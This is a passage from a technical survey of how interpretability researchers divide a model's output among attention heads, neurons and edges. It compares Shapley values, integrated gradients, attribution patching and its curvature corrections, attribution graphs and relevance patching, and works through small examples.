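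Consistency limits how a rule for two components can extend to more. With a mild extra condition, Friedman's 2004 results imply that integrated gradients is the only additive, consistent extension of its rule for pairs, and the same is true of serial sharing. The Shapley value's rule for pairs has several consistent extensions, but only one is also scale invariant and treats all components alike. Under these conditions, choosing how to split a²b between two heads also determines how to split the effect of 144 heads.

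Consistency is closely related to the idea of a potential, a single function from which one can derive every component's credit. *Potential, Consistency, and Cost Allocation Prices* develops both ideas for cost allocation and uses consistency to characterise integrated gradients and its weighted variants. If f is 0 when every component is at 0, the potential for integrated gradients is

P(x) = ∫₀¹ f(tx)/t dt

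and component i's credit is xᵢ ∂P/∂xᵢ. For a + 2b + 4ab, the potential is a + 2b + 2ab. The credits at (1, 1) are then 1 + 2 = 3 for A and 2 + 2 = 4 for B, as before. This also explains why integrated gradients is consistent. Once C's credit is settled, what remains is a ∂P/∂a + b ∂P/∂b, so P with c held fixed serves as the potential for the smaller problem.

In SHAP, a popular family of Shapley-based scores for a model's input features, "consistency" has a different meaning, which involves comparing two models. If a feature's marginal effects are at least as large in the second model as in the first, whatever the values of the other features, its score must not be lower in the second model. The economist H. P. Young had earlier called this strong monotonicity. This property differs from demand monotonicity, which keeps the function fixed and changes an input.

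Lundberg and Lee, who created SHAP, argued that their consistency axiom makes symmetry unnecessary for deriving the Shapley value. Sundararajan and Najmi give a counterexample using a product of three features. Their rule is to switch the features on in a fixed order and credit each with the change it causes, which gives the last feature all the credit. This rule satisfies all three of Lundberg and Lee's axioms, but the Shapley value gives each feature 1/3 of the credit.

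### Splitting a head into parts

Researchers can patch either whole heads or the individual numbers (loosely, neurons) that make up a head's output. If credit belongs to the head, it shouldn't depend on this choice. Samet and Tauman impose the same requirement on the price of a bundle.

Suppose the metric is a·b₁·b₂, where head A outputs a, head B outputs b₁ and b₂, and all three numbers go from 0 to 1.

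| Rule | B's credit as one component | B's credit as two components |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 |
| Integrated gradients | 2/3 | 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 |

When B is one component, A and B must both be on for the metric to be 1, so the Shapley value gives each half the credit. Splitting B into b₁ and b₂ makes three equal components, which raises B's total share to 2/3. Integrated gradients follows the same straight line whether or not B is split. If b₁ and b₂ both equal u, the metric is au², and B gets 2/3 either way because u appears twice. In general, splitting a head never changes its total credit under integrated gradients, because the slope along the head's whole output is the sum of the slopes along its parts, each multiplied by that part's movement.

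The Shapley value's failure follows from a more general conflict. A complete rule cannot pass the splitting test if it uses only the results of switching components fully on or off and gives equal credit to components with interchangeable roles in those results. Such a rule must give each number 1/3 when there are three switches and each head 1/2 when there are two, however it treats other metrics. Integrated gradients avoids this conflict because it also uses blends of the two activations, which distinguish au² from au.

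One could instead divide the effect between the heads first and then divide each head's credit among its parts. This keeps B's credit at 1/2 and gives b₁ and b₂ 1/4 each, but a gets 1/2 even though all three numbers play the same role in the product. Sundararajan and Najmi raise this objection to Deep SHAP, which applies the Shapley value layer by layer. Under Deep SHAP, x₃ gets half of the credit if a network computes the product as (x₁x₂)x₃, but x₁ gets half if the network computes it as x₁(x₂x₃).

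The credit a component receives under Shapley values therefore depends partly on how the researcher chose the components. A claim that a head accounts for half of an effect is incomplete unless the researcher also lists the other components and states how finely they were divided.

### What complete credits can't reveal

Another kind of impossibility result shows that credits can satisfy a compatible set of axioms and still fail at a task people want to use them for. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau and colleagues (2022) prove that complete and linear scores for a model's inputs, such as integrated gradients and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at some inferences about the model's behaviour.

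The simplest such inference is whether slightly raising an input, or here a component's activation, would raise or lower the metric. Compare two metrics that depend only on A, whose activation goes from 0 to 1:

- The first metric is a, so it rises steadily from 0 to 1.
- The second rises with slope 2 until it reaches 1.5 at a = 0.75, then falls with slope −2 and ends at 1.

Under completeness, A gets a credit of 1 for both metrics. But if *a* rises slightly above its clean value, the first metric increases and the second decreases.

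The same method works with many components. We can add to any metric a function of a alone that changes somewhere between the corrupted and clean values but is flat near the clean one. This doesn't affect how the metric responds to small changes around the clean run. By additivity, completeness and dummy, A's credit shifts by the size of the added change, and the other credits stay the same. We can choose any size for that change, so any credit for A is compatible with any behaviour near the clean run.

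Any test that uses only the credits must treat two metrics alike if they have the same credits, even if they respond in opposite ways. If the test answers "raises" with probability p, it is right with probability p for one metric and 1 − p for the other. A biased coin could match this without using the credits.

The theorem requires the class of possible models to be rich enough to include the modified metric, which is easily true of neural networks. The baseline, here the corrupted activation, must also lie outside the region that the question is about, to leave room for the detour. The theorem shows that credits can fail in this way, but not how often they do in trained models. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, interpret it similarly, as a warning about drawing conclusions under assumptions that are too general.

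The argument also applies to components, because the part of a network after a set of heads is itself a function of their activations, and the proof does not require its variables to be inputs. It therefore covers the question of whether amplifying a head slightly would strengthen a behaviour. A researcher can answer that question directly from the gradient at the clean activation. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly advise that, once the question is precise, evaluating the model repeatedly can work better than a complex attribution method.

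The theorem doesn't directly cover the usual patching question of what happens when a component returns all the way to its corrupted value. That question includes the baseline, and a single patch answers it. But when components interact, their credits can still be uninformative about the answer. For example, credits of 3 for A and 4 for B fit both a + 2b + 4ab and 3a + 4b, although noising A lowers the first metric by 5 and the second by 3.

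Even the sign of a Shapley value can be misleading. If name mover 9.6 and its bypass are the two participants, the head's Shapley value is the average of its denoising effect (1.085) and its noising effect (−0.473), or about 0.31. Removing the head from the clean run raises the logit difference, so the positive value does not mean that the model needs the head.

These failures concern particular inferences and leave open whether a joint effect can be divided sensibly. Some later papers describe the theorem too broadly. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) says it proves that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but integrated gradients has both. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) presents it as a conflict among reasonable requirements. That paper's broader view, that choosing a method means choosing which axioms to keep, fits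 the cost-sharing theorems better than this one. *It Pays to Brag?* (2026), a paper on fair credit, also separates limits on explaining a model's behaviour from rules for allocating credit.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) offers a more general test, under which an explanation is informative only if it narrows down how the function might behave beyond what the prediction already shows. An explanation can be faithful to the model and still fail this test. For example, the gradient of a piecewise constant function is zero almost everywhere, which is accurate but doesn't show where the function jumps.

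Taimeskhanov and Garreau warn that the same credits can satisfy completeness for every baseline only if the function is constant. The credits would have to sum to f(x) − f(x′) for every baseline x′, which requires f(x′) to be the same everywhere. A head's complete credit from patching is therefore defined for a particular pair of runs, not for a clean prompt alone.

### Many equally good models

Caraker and colleagues' own theorem is about ranking input features when training could have produced many equally good models. They want a ranking to have three properties:

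- Faithful: it matches the importance of the features in the model.
- Stable: it stays the same when one retrains the model.
- Complete: it ranks every pair of features. This has nothing to do with credits summing to a total.

Suppose two features are strongly correlated, such as income and debt-to-income ratio in a lending model. Two training runs may produce models that predict equally well, one relying more on income and the other on the ratio. A faithful ranking must order the features differently for the two models, while a stable one must use the same order for both. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the pair unranked, which makes it incomplete.

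Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. They propose averaging SHAP scores over many retrained models and reporting interchangeable features as tied. They estimate that averaging over at least 25 models brings the rate of reversals below 1%.

This impossibility is narrower than its name suggests. Caraker and colleagues accept that SHAP correctly computes each model's Shapley values, and their theorem doesn't contradict this. Activation patching usually studies one trained network, such as GPT-2 small, so the conflict doesn't arise when a researcher divides a joint effect within it. It could arise if the researcher wanted a ranking to hold for every model trained in the same way. The researcher would first need a way to match components between models, because head 9.6 may do entirely different jobs in two training runs, whereas income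 is the same feature in every lending model.

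## Linear estimates of credit

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both require many evaluations of a network. Even the single effects take one run per component, which is too slow for components as small as neurons. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts about 2.7 billion neuron activations when Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model, reads a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching estimates all the single effects from three passes through the model. Nanda introduced it as a quick way to find components worth testing with actual patching.

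### One slope per component

Suppose a researcher noises one component, whose activation is a in the clean run and a′ in the corrupted run. Let m(a) be the metric as a function of this activation, with the rest of the model running on the clean prompt. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates m near a by a straight line:

m(a′) ≈ m(a) + (a′ − a) · ∇m(a)

Here ∇m(a) is the gradient, which lists the slope of the metric in each number of the activation. The single effect is m(a) − m(a′), so its estimate is

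(a − a′) · ∇m(a)

For a denoising effect, the researcher takes the gradient in the corrupted run instead.

One forward pass on each prompt gives a and a′ for every component, and one backward pass through the unpatched run gives all the gradients, so no component needs its own pass. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, starts from the metric and applies the chain rule layer by layer towards the input. By the time it reaches a component, it has computed how the metric responds to that component's output through all the later layers. Nanda estimated that scoring every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL would be about 30,000 times faster with this method than with patching.

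On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the estimates were good for attention heads and most whole layers, but poor for the residual stream and MLP 0. Linear estimates are most accurate for small changes, and because of layer normalisation, the size of a change matters relative to the rest of the stream. Replacing the whole stream is therefore a large change, while replacing one head's output is usually a small one.

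Attribution patching corresponds to marginal-cost pricing in cost sharing. It satisfies additivity, dummy, symmetry and affine scale invariance, but its scores need not sum to the joint effect. Rescaling them to match the joint effect would break additivity. For example, rescaling the scores for a + 2b + 4ab would change them from 5 and 6 to about 3.18 and 3.82, while rescaling the scores for a + 2b and 4ab separately and adding the results would give 3 and 4.

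### Two different errors

Attribution patching can misestimate the effect of a single component, and it can fail to divide the joint effect among components. Two small metrics show that each error can occur without the other. In both, a and b are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

| Metric | Single effects by noising | Gradient estimates | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + 2b + 4ab | 5, 6 | 5, 6 | 7 |
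| a² + 2b | 1, 2 | 2, 2 | 3 |

The metric a + 2b + 4ab is linear in each head when the other is held fixed, so the gradient gives both single effects exactly, but those effects sum to 11 instead of the total of 7. In a² + 2b, the heads don't interact and the single effects divide the total correctly, but the slope at a = 1 is twice A's effect.

The next terms of the Taylor expansion separate the errors. Let δᵢ be the shift in component i from its clean to its corrupted value, gᵢ the gradient, and Hᵢⱼ the second derivatives of the metric in components i and j. If no component feeds into another, patching all of them changes the metric by approximately

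Σ gᵢ·δᵢ + ½ Σ δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + Σ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ

with the last sum running over pairs. Attribution patching keeps only the terms with gᵢ. The terms with Hᵢᵢ correct the single effects, and the terms with Hᵢⱼ, called cross terms, measure how pairs interact. For a + 2b + 4ab, the three sums are −11, 0 and 4, which add up to the correct change of −7. A better estimate of the single effects supplies only the terms with Hᵢᵢ, which are already zero here.

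### Scores in different layers

Nanda points out that the scores of the heads in one layer sum to the score of that attention layer, but that scores don't add up across layers. Suppose head B copies head A and the metric is B's output. The metric then has a slope of 1 with respect to each head's output. When both outputs go from 1 to 0, each head gets a score of 1, so the scores sum to 2, although the joint effect is 1. The model in this example is entirely linear, so curvature doesn't cause the double counting.

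Scoring the connections between components, or edges, gives a finer breakdown. The input to a later component is a sum of earlier outputs, so the researcher can multiply the shift in each earlier output by the gradient at the later component's input. These products sum to the score of that input. This method, called edge attribution patching, needs no extra passes because it reuses the same activations and gradients. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that it scored 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small on 100 examples in 1.6 seconds. The scores of edges into one component can be added, but edges at different depths may count the same effect more than once.

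### Early repairs

Kramár and colleagues looked for components that matter but get a score near zero, and found two common causes. One is saturated attention. When a head gives almost all its weight to one token, the softmax function is nearly flat, so the gradient for queries and keys is small even though a full patch may move the attention to another token. Their corrected method, AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

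The other cause is cancellation. A component's direct effect on the output may nearly cancel its effect through later layers, so a small error in either can make the estimated total far too small. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This makes a search less likely to miss a component, but absolute values can't serve as credits, because a metric and its negative give a component the same positive score, whereas additivity requires the two scores to sum to zero.

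The linear estimate can also be useful even when it is wrong. Patching a backup head's activation fully from one run to the other may leave the metric unchanged, even though the metric responds strongly at intermediate values. Nanda notes that the head's gradient can then be large, which helps reveal a head that ordinary patching would miss. The score still can't be clearly interpreted as a share of the joint effect.

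### Correcting for downstream curvature

Zhang and Wang trace most of the error in single effects to the network after the patched component. For one component with shift δ, they write the true change in the metric minus the linear estimate as

E = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ)

where H is the Hessian of the metric in that component's activation and Φ is the remainder. If H changes at a rate of at most L along the patch, |Φ| is at most L‖δ‖³/6.

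A simpler correction would use only the local curvature, meaning the curvature of the component's own activation function. Zhang and Wang compared local curvature with the curvature of the metric in three model families. The metric's curvature was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting with local curvature produced errors above 750%, which was worse than no correction.

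The formula needs only the product Hδ, not the whole Hessian, which would be impractical to compute for a long activation vector. The researcher computes the gradient, takes its dot product with δ, and differentiates the result to get Hδ. This takes one extra backward pass, and multiplying Hδ by δ/2 gives the correction.

The same quantity gives a reliability score:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 × |linear estimate|)

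An R near 0 means the correction would barely change the estimate, and an R near 1 means the correction is about as large as the estimate. In Pythia-410M, flagging every component with R above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But this flagged 40% of the components, and only 36% of those had such an error. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, correcting only components with R above 0.1 achieved 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute.

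A single correction can overshoot if the patch is large. For the metric a³ with a going from 1 to 0, the true effect is 1, the linear estimate is 3 and the corrected estimate is 0. The multi-step version divides the patch into K equal steps and recomputes the slope and curvature at the start of each. In this example, its estimate is 1 − 1/K², which is 0.75 for two steps and 0.96 for five. In general, the bound on the remainder shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

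Zhang and Wang measured errors on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The metric was the log-probability of the correct token.

| Model and task | Linear estimate | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, greater-than | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
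| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

The five-step version cut the error by 82% on IOI in Llama-3.1-8B, but by less than 10% on factual recall in the two larger models. In Pythia-410M, a single correction overshot and more than doubled the error. On factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, using gradients at ten points along each head's path did no better than the five-step version, and both left an error of about 41%. Some patches therefore seem to need much finer steps than either method used.

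On the IOI task, head 4.11 of GPT-2 small has a true effect of 0.765, which ranks seventh among the 144 heads. The linear estimate is only 0.174, which ranks 27th. The correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The reliability score is (0.404 − 0.174)/0.174 = 1.32, so the method flags the head. However, the correction recovers only about 39% of the missing effect.

### The missing cross terms

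All these comparisons patch one component at a time. Zhang and Wang prove a bound on the error in the sum of the single effects, which is a different quantity from the joint effect when components interact. For a + 2b + 4ab, neither head has curvature of its own, so both reliability scores and both corrections are 0, but the estimates still sum to 11.

Zhang and Wang acknowledge that a joint patch adds the cross terms δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ. They leave these out because the terms don't affect a ranking by single effects, and they estimate that measuring them would take on the order of n² Hessian-vector products for n components. About n products should be enough, because a product with the shift of one component gives its cross terms with all the others. These products would cover every pair only to second order, and the researcher would still need a rule for dividing each cross term between two components.

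How the correction is computed matters here. To save time, Zhang and Wang describe calculating one product for all the components together and then reading off each component's part. If all the shifts enter the product at once, component i's part is

½ δᵢᵀ(Hᵢ₁δ₁ + … + Hᵢₙδₙ)

This includes half of every cross term that involves i. In the example, it would change the scores from 5 and 6 to 3 and 4, which sum to 7 but no longer estimate the single effects. For any quadratic metric, these scores equal the integrated-gradients credits, because the slope changes at a constant rate along the straight line. To correct a single effect, the product must include only that component's shift.

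*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) discusses the same mixing of terms and describes a way to estimate each component's own curvature by giving every shift a random sign. The cross terms change sign between draws, so they average out over many draws but add noise when there are few. For a + 2b + 4ab, each draw gives both heads an estimate of either +4 or −4, although their own curvature is 0.

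Zhang and colleagues' main method corrects linear estimates without using curvature. It patches a small sample of components and shifts the remaining estimates by the sample's median error. It also patches the components with the largest estimates. With 256 exact measurements per layer of Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the mean error by 17 to 26% compared with using the same runtime to patch only the components with the largest estimates. They caution that accurate estimates of isolated effects don't guarantee a faithful account of a circuit whose components change together.

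### Making credits add up by freezing

Another approach is to change the model so that the interactions disappear. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, did this at Anthropic to build attribution graphs, which show how features inside a model contribute to one another and to its output on a given prompt. The construction has three steps:

1. Replace the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to reproduce their outputs from sparsely active features.
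2. Add the transcoder's reconstruction errors back as constants, so that every activation matches the original model on this prompt.
3. Freeze the attention weights and the denominators of the normalisation layers at their values on this prompt.

In the resulting model, a feature's input before its activation threshold is a linear function of the earlier features, tokens and error terms. Each edge's weight is the source's activation times its slope in that function, and the weights of the edges into a feature sum to its input. The weights measure contributions relative to zero, so they don't divide up the difference between a clean and a corrupted run.

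A linear function is additively separable, so every path method gives the same credits for a feature's input. In this sense, Ameisen and colleagues can call attribution "a well-defined, principled operation". But the result holds for the frozen model, and the choice of what to freeze already determines how to credit the interactions in the original model.

Suppose the product in a + 2b + 4ab is an attention weight set by A times content supplied by B. Freezing the attention weight at its clean value turns 4ab into 4b, which credits the whole interaction to B. The table compares this rule with other linear rules, again with both heads going from 0 to 1.

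| Rule | Credit of A | Credit of B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient in the corrupted run | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Gradient in the clean run | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Freeze A's factor in the product | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Freeze B's factor in the product | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Give each factor half of the product | 3 | 4 | 7 |

Freezing A's factor gives the same credits as switching A first and B second. Freezing attention therefore amounts to choosing an order in which the attention pattern switches before the content. That order may be convenient, but the axioms give no reason to prefer it to the reverse.

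Freezing attention can hide the main part of a computation. Ameisen and colleagues use a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt". An induction head finds the earlier "Aunt" and copies the name after it. In the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the earlier "Sally" leads directly to the prediction of "Sally", but the graph doesn't show why the model attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless". *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library for building such graphs, still freezes attention and lists this as a limitation. One possible remedy is to credit pairs of features for an attention score.

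Normalisation raises a similar problem. If a component lengthens the residual stream without changing its direction, normalisation removes the change and the output stays the same, but the component still gets credit when the denominator is frozen. The rule therefore satisfies the dummy axiom in the modified model but can violate it in the original.

The modified model also responds differently to interventions. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that it behaves identically to the original only on the given input. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed both models, the resulting changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the changes point in the same direction. The differences grew over further layers. The graphs still contain useful information about the original model, since the researchers' measure of how strongly one feature influences another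 had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of real ablations. This measure follows paths through many edges and uses absolute values, so it ranks influences without dividing the output into signed credits.

### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the original components but changes the backward pass. In *RelP*, Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) took the rules for this pass from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for explaining a network's output. That method starts with the value of the metric and passes it back through the network, with each layer dividing what it receives among its inputs. The rules are designed to conserve the total from layer to layer.

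RelP multiplies each activation difference by the coefficient that these rules produce, where attribution patching would use the gradient. The main rules for a transformer are:

- Attention: treat the attention weights as constants.
- Normalisation: treat the denominator as a constant.
- Activation functions such as GELU, which multiply their input by a factor that depends on it: treat the factor as a constant.
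- Multiplicative gates, in which an MLP multiplies two computed values: give half of the product to each factor.

Several rules are possible for linear layers, one of which gives positive contributions more weight than negative ones. RelP takes two forward passes and one backward pass, like attribution patching.

RelP scores can fail to sum to the joint patching effect even when relevance is conserved. Conservation applies to activation times coefficient, but RelP multiplies the coefficient by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations. Suppose a gate computes ab, and both a and b are 3 in the clean run and 1 in the corrupted run. The clean output of 9 is split equally, with 4.5 for each input, so each coefficient is 4.5 / 3 = 1.5. Each RelP score is then 2 × 1.5 = 3. The scores sum to 6, while the joint effect is 9 − 1 = 8. For this gate, they would sum to the joint effect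 if both corrupted activations were zero.

The credits also depend on how the network carries out a calculation. In a gated MLP, each factor of a product gets half the credit, but in attention the content gets all of it and the attention weight gets none. Even when the half-and-half rule is applied at every multiplication, the credits can depend on the order of multiplication. For example, suppose the network computes a²b and both inputs go from 0 to 1. If it computes (a × a) × b, A and B each get 1/2. If it computes a × (a × b), A gets 3/4 and B gets 1/4. Integrated gradients gives A 2/3 and B 1/3 in both cases.

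Sundararajan, Taly and Yan call the missing property implementation invariance, which requires that two networks that compute the same function give the same credits. Ordinary gradients have this property because the chain rule gives the same derivative no matter how the function is broken into steps. For internal components, the requirement applies to the part of the network after them. Changing the backward rules removes this guarantee, so a RelP score is incomplete without a list of the rules used to compute it.

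| Method | Completeness | Additivity | Dummy axiom | Implementation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edges of an attribution graph | For a feature's input, measured from zero | Yes | In the frozen model | No |
| RelP | Not in general | Yes, if the rules only freeze or halve factors | Can fail at normalisation | No |

RelP can nevertheless estimate single effects much better than the gradient. Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and attribution patching, which uses the gradient, with real patching on 100 IOI prompt pairs that swapped the names. For the MLPs of GPT-2 large, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. These results support using RelP to find important components, but correlation doesn't depend on the overall scale of the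 scores, so a high correlation doesn't mean that the scores sum to the joint effect.

The propagation rules are also useful for fine-grained searches. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a gradient-based search to find about 100 MLP neurons that could control a model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses RelP to build attribution graphs from neurons. This avoids training a transcoder but still depends on the rules.

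How much the findings change with the method seems to depend on the task and on how much of the ranking one uses. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared two methods, RelP and edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, on six tasks and five models. The two methods' scores for heads and MLPs had a mean rank correlation of only 0.36. The circuits they found for the same task shared 23% of the components that appeared in either one. Circuits that the integrated-gradients method found for two different tasks shared 56%, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

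*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports much closer agreement in Pythia-1B, where RelP and integrated gradients shared 44 of their top 50 neurons. All 18 neurons in the final circuit were among the top 35 by both methods. The paper also explains that neither ranking determines whether a neuron's score should include its effects through later MLPs. Leaving these effects out gives too little credit to neurons that work through later MLPs, while including them can credit both an earlier and a later neuron for the same change in the output.

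## Integrated gradients on internal components

Integrated gradients takes the gradient at several points between the corrupted and the clean run, so a near-zero gradient in one run distorts the result less. For a network's inputs, these points lie on a straight line from one input to the other. For components inside the network, a researcher can either blend their activations directly or blend the two prompts and let the network compute the activations. Papers use the name "integrated gradients" for both procedures and for a mixture of the two, although all three can assign different credit to the same component.

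### Three procedures with one name

Let h₁ to hₙ be the outputs of n components in the same layer, so none feeds into another. Let t go from 0 (corrupted) to 1 (clean), and let Δhᵢ be component i's clean output minus its corrupted output. Let gᵢ(t) be the gradient of the metric with respect to hᵢ at t.

The version that the cost-sharing axioms single out moves the activations themselves along a straight line. At time t, each output is a blend of its corrupted and clean values, and component i's credit is

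Δhᵢ · ∫₀¹ gᵢ(t) dt

Conductance, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan proposed in 2018, blends the inputs instead. Nobody can average two words, but a language model turns each token into a vector, its embedding, before the first layer, and a researcher can blend the embeddings of two prompts. The network then computes every hᵢ(t) itself. Because the network is nonlinear, the activations usually follow a curve. Component i's credit is

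∫₀¹ gᵢ(t) · hᵢ′(t) dt

where hᵢ′(t) is the rate at which its output changes.

The mixture is edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024). It takes the gradients at blended inputs, as conductance does, but averages them and multiplies the average by the endpoint difference Δhᵢ. EAP-IG scores edges, so it uses the gradient at the input of the receiving component. The same formula scores whole components if the gradient is taken at the component's output.

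A small example shows how the three differ. Suppose the input is a single number x that goes from 0 to 1, with h₁ = x, h₂ = x², and the metric m = h₁h₂. The joint effect is 1. The slope of m in h₁ is h₂, and its slope in h₂ is h₁.

- On the straight line, h₁ = h₂ = t, so both slopes are t and average 1/2.
- On the curve, h₁ = t and h₂ = t². Conductance gives h₁ the integral of t², which is 1/3, and h₂ the integral of t · 2t, which is 2/3.
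- EAP-IG multiplies both endpoint differences, which are 1, by the average slopes on the curve. These are 1/3 for h₁ and 1/2 for h₂.

| Procedure | Credit of h₁ | Credit of h₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line between activations | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Conductance | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| EAP-IG | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| One component at a time, the other clean | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the last row, the name refers to yet another method. Zhang and Wang move a single head's activation from clean to corrupted while every other head keeps its clean output. Integrating the gradient along that path gives exactly the head's single effect, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, so these scores have all the problems of single effects.

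Papers sometimes use the same label for different procedures. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, credits EAP-IG to Hanna and colleagues but writes it as a path between two activations of one component. Zhang and Wang describe it as moving all activations together. The MIB benchmark uses separate names, EAP-IG-inputs for Hanna and colleagues' version and EAP-IG-activations for a version that blends activations one layer at a time. With one step, Hanna and colleagues' formula reduces to plain edge attribution patching, but Arora and colleagues note in their paper on neuron circuits that this isn't true of the version in MIB.

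### A faster formula for conductance

For each input feature, the original definition of conductance multiplies the feature's change by the feature's effect on the neuron and the neuron's effect on the output, integrates this product over the path, and then sums the results over all features. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that computing conductance this way required special gradient code and scaled poorly.

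Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, moved conductance's sum over input features inside the integral. By the chain rule, the features' separate effects on the neuron add up to hᵢ′(t), the total rate of change of its activation. Conductance is therefore a path method applied to a hidden layer, where the network's response to the blended inputs determines the path. Shrikumar and colleagues named this form neuron integrated gradients. Computing it involves running the network on a series of blended inputs, multiplying the neuron's gradient at each step by the change in its activation since the previous step, and summing the products.

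EAP-IG already runs the network on such a series, so a researcher who saves the activations at each step could compute conductance from the same forward and backward passes.

### When the credits add up

The straight-line method and conductance are both path methods. At each moment, the products gᵢ(t) · hᵢ′(t) sum to the metric's rate of change, so the credits sum to the joint effect. For conductance, this requires the metric to depend on the input only through h₁ to hₙ.

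EAP-IG follows the curve but replaces hᵢ′(t) with its average, Δhᵢ. Conductance minus the EAP-IG score is then

∫₀¹ gᵢ(t) · (hᵢ′(t) − Δhᵢ) dt

When the component is a single number, this is the covariance between the component's slope and its speed along the route. It is zero if the component moves at a steady speed, as h₁ does, or if its slope is constant. In the example, h₂ moves fastest near the clean end, where its slope is also largest. Its covariance is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6, which is the amount missing from the total. If h₂ moves fastest at the start, with h₂ = 2x − x², the EAP-IG scores are 2/3 and 1/2, which sum to 7/6.

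Using few steps adds another error. Hanna and colleagues use five steps and average the gradients at t = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, which includes the clean input but not the corrupted one. For h₂ = x², this gives scores of 0.44 and 0.6. Their sum, 1.04, is close to the joint effect only because the two errors happen to offset each other.

The procedures differ most when an activation changes along the path but returns to its starting value. Suppose h₂ = x(1 − x), which is 0 in both runs but positive in between. The joint effect is 0, and the straight line gives both components zero credit. Conductance gives h₁ a credit of 1/6 and h₂ a credit of −1/6, which violates the local dummy axiom because h₂ has the same activation in both runs. EAP-IG gives h₂ zero credit because Δh₂ is 0, but it still gives h₁ 1/6, so its scores sum to 1/6 instead of 0.

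For the heads of one transformer layer, the two complete methods also divide different totals. Blending the heads' outputs while the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt gives credits that sum to the joint noising effect. Blending the prompts also changes the residual stream that bypasses the heads, so the conductances of the heads and the bypass together sum to the whole difference between the two runs. The heads' share of that sum may not equal the result of any patching experiment.

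### Half of every cross term

A second-order expansion shows what the straight-line credits include. As before, let δᵢ be component i's shift from clean to corrupted, gᵢ its gradient in the clean run, and Hᵢⱼ the second derivatives of the metric in components i and j. After all the components have moved a fraction s of the way towards their corrupted values, component i's gradient is approximately

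gᵢ + s (Hᵢ₁δ₁ + … + Hᵢₙδₙ)

The average of s over the path is 1/2. Multiplying the average gradient by δᵢ gives the change that component i causes:

gᵢ · δᵢ + ½ δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + ½ Σ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ

where the sum runs over all j other than i. The middle term is the component's own curvature, which also belongs to its single effect. The last sum contains half of each cross term, and component j gets the other half. For a + 2b + 4ab, A's change is −5 + 0 + 2 = −3 and B's is −6 + 0 + 2 = −4, so the credits are 3 and 4. The Shapley value gives the same split for any quadratic metric, so the two methods start to disagree only at third order.

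The bracketed term in the expansion is component i's part of the product of the Hessian and the joint shift, so computing this product once gives the term for every parallel component.

As with single effects, the expansion can be very inaccurate over a large shift. For a²b, when a and b both go from 1 to 0, it gives each a credit of 0 instead of 2/3 for a and 1/3 for b. Taking K equal steps along the joint path again gives 1 − 1/K² times the correct values.

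### Predicting ablations on MNIST

Complete credits predict the effect of resetting a whole layer, but they may not accurately predict the effect of resetting part of it. Shrikumar and colleagues tested this on a network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They chose the 10% of neurons in a layer whose activations differed most from their values on a black image, and reset them to those values. They then compared the change in the output with the sum of those neurons' credits.

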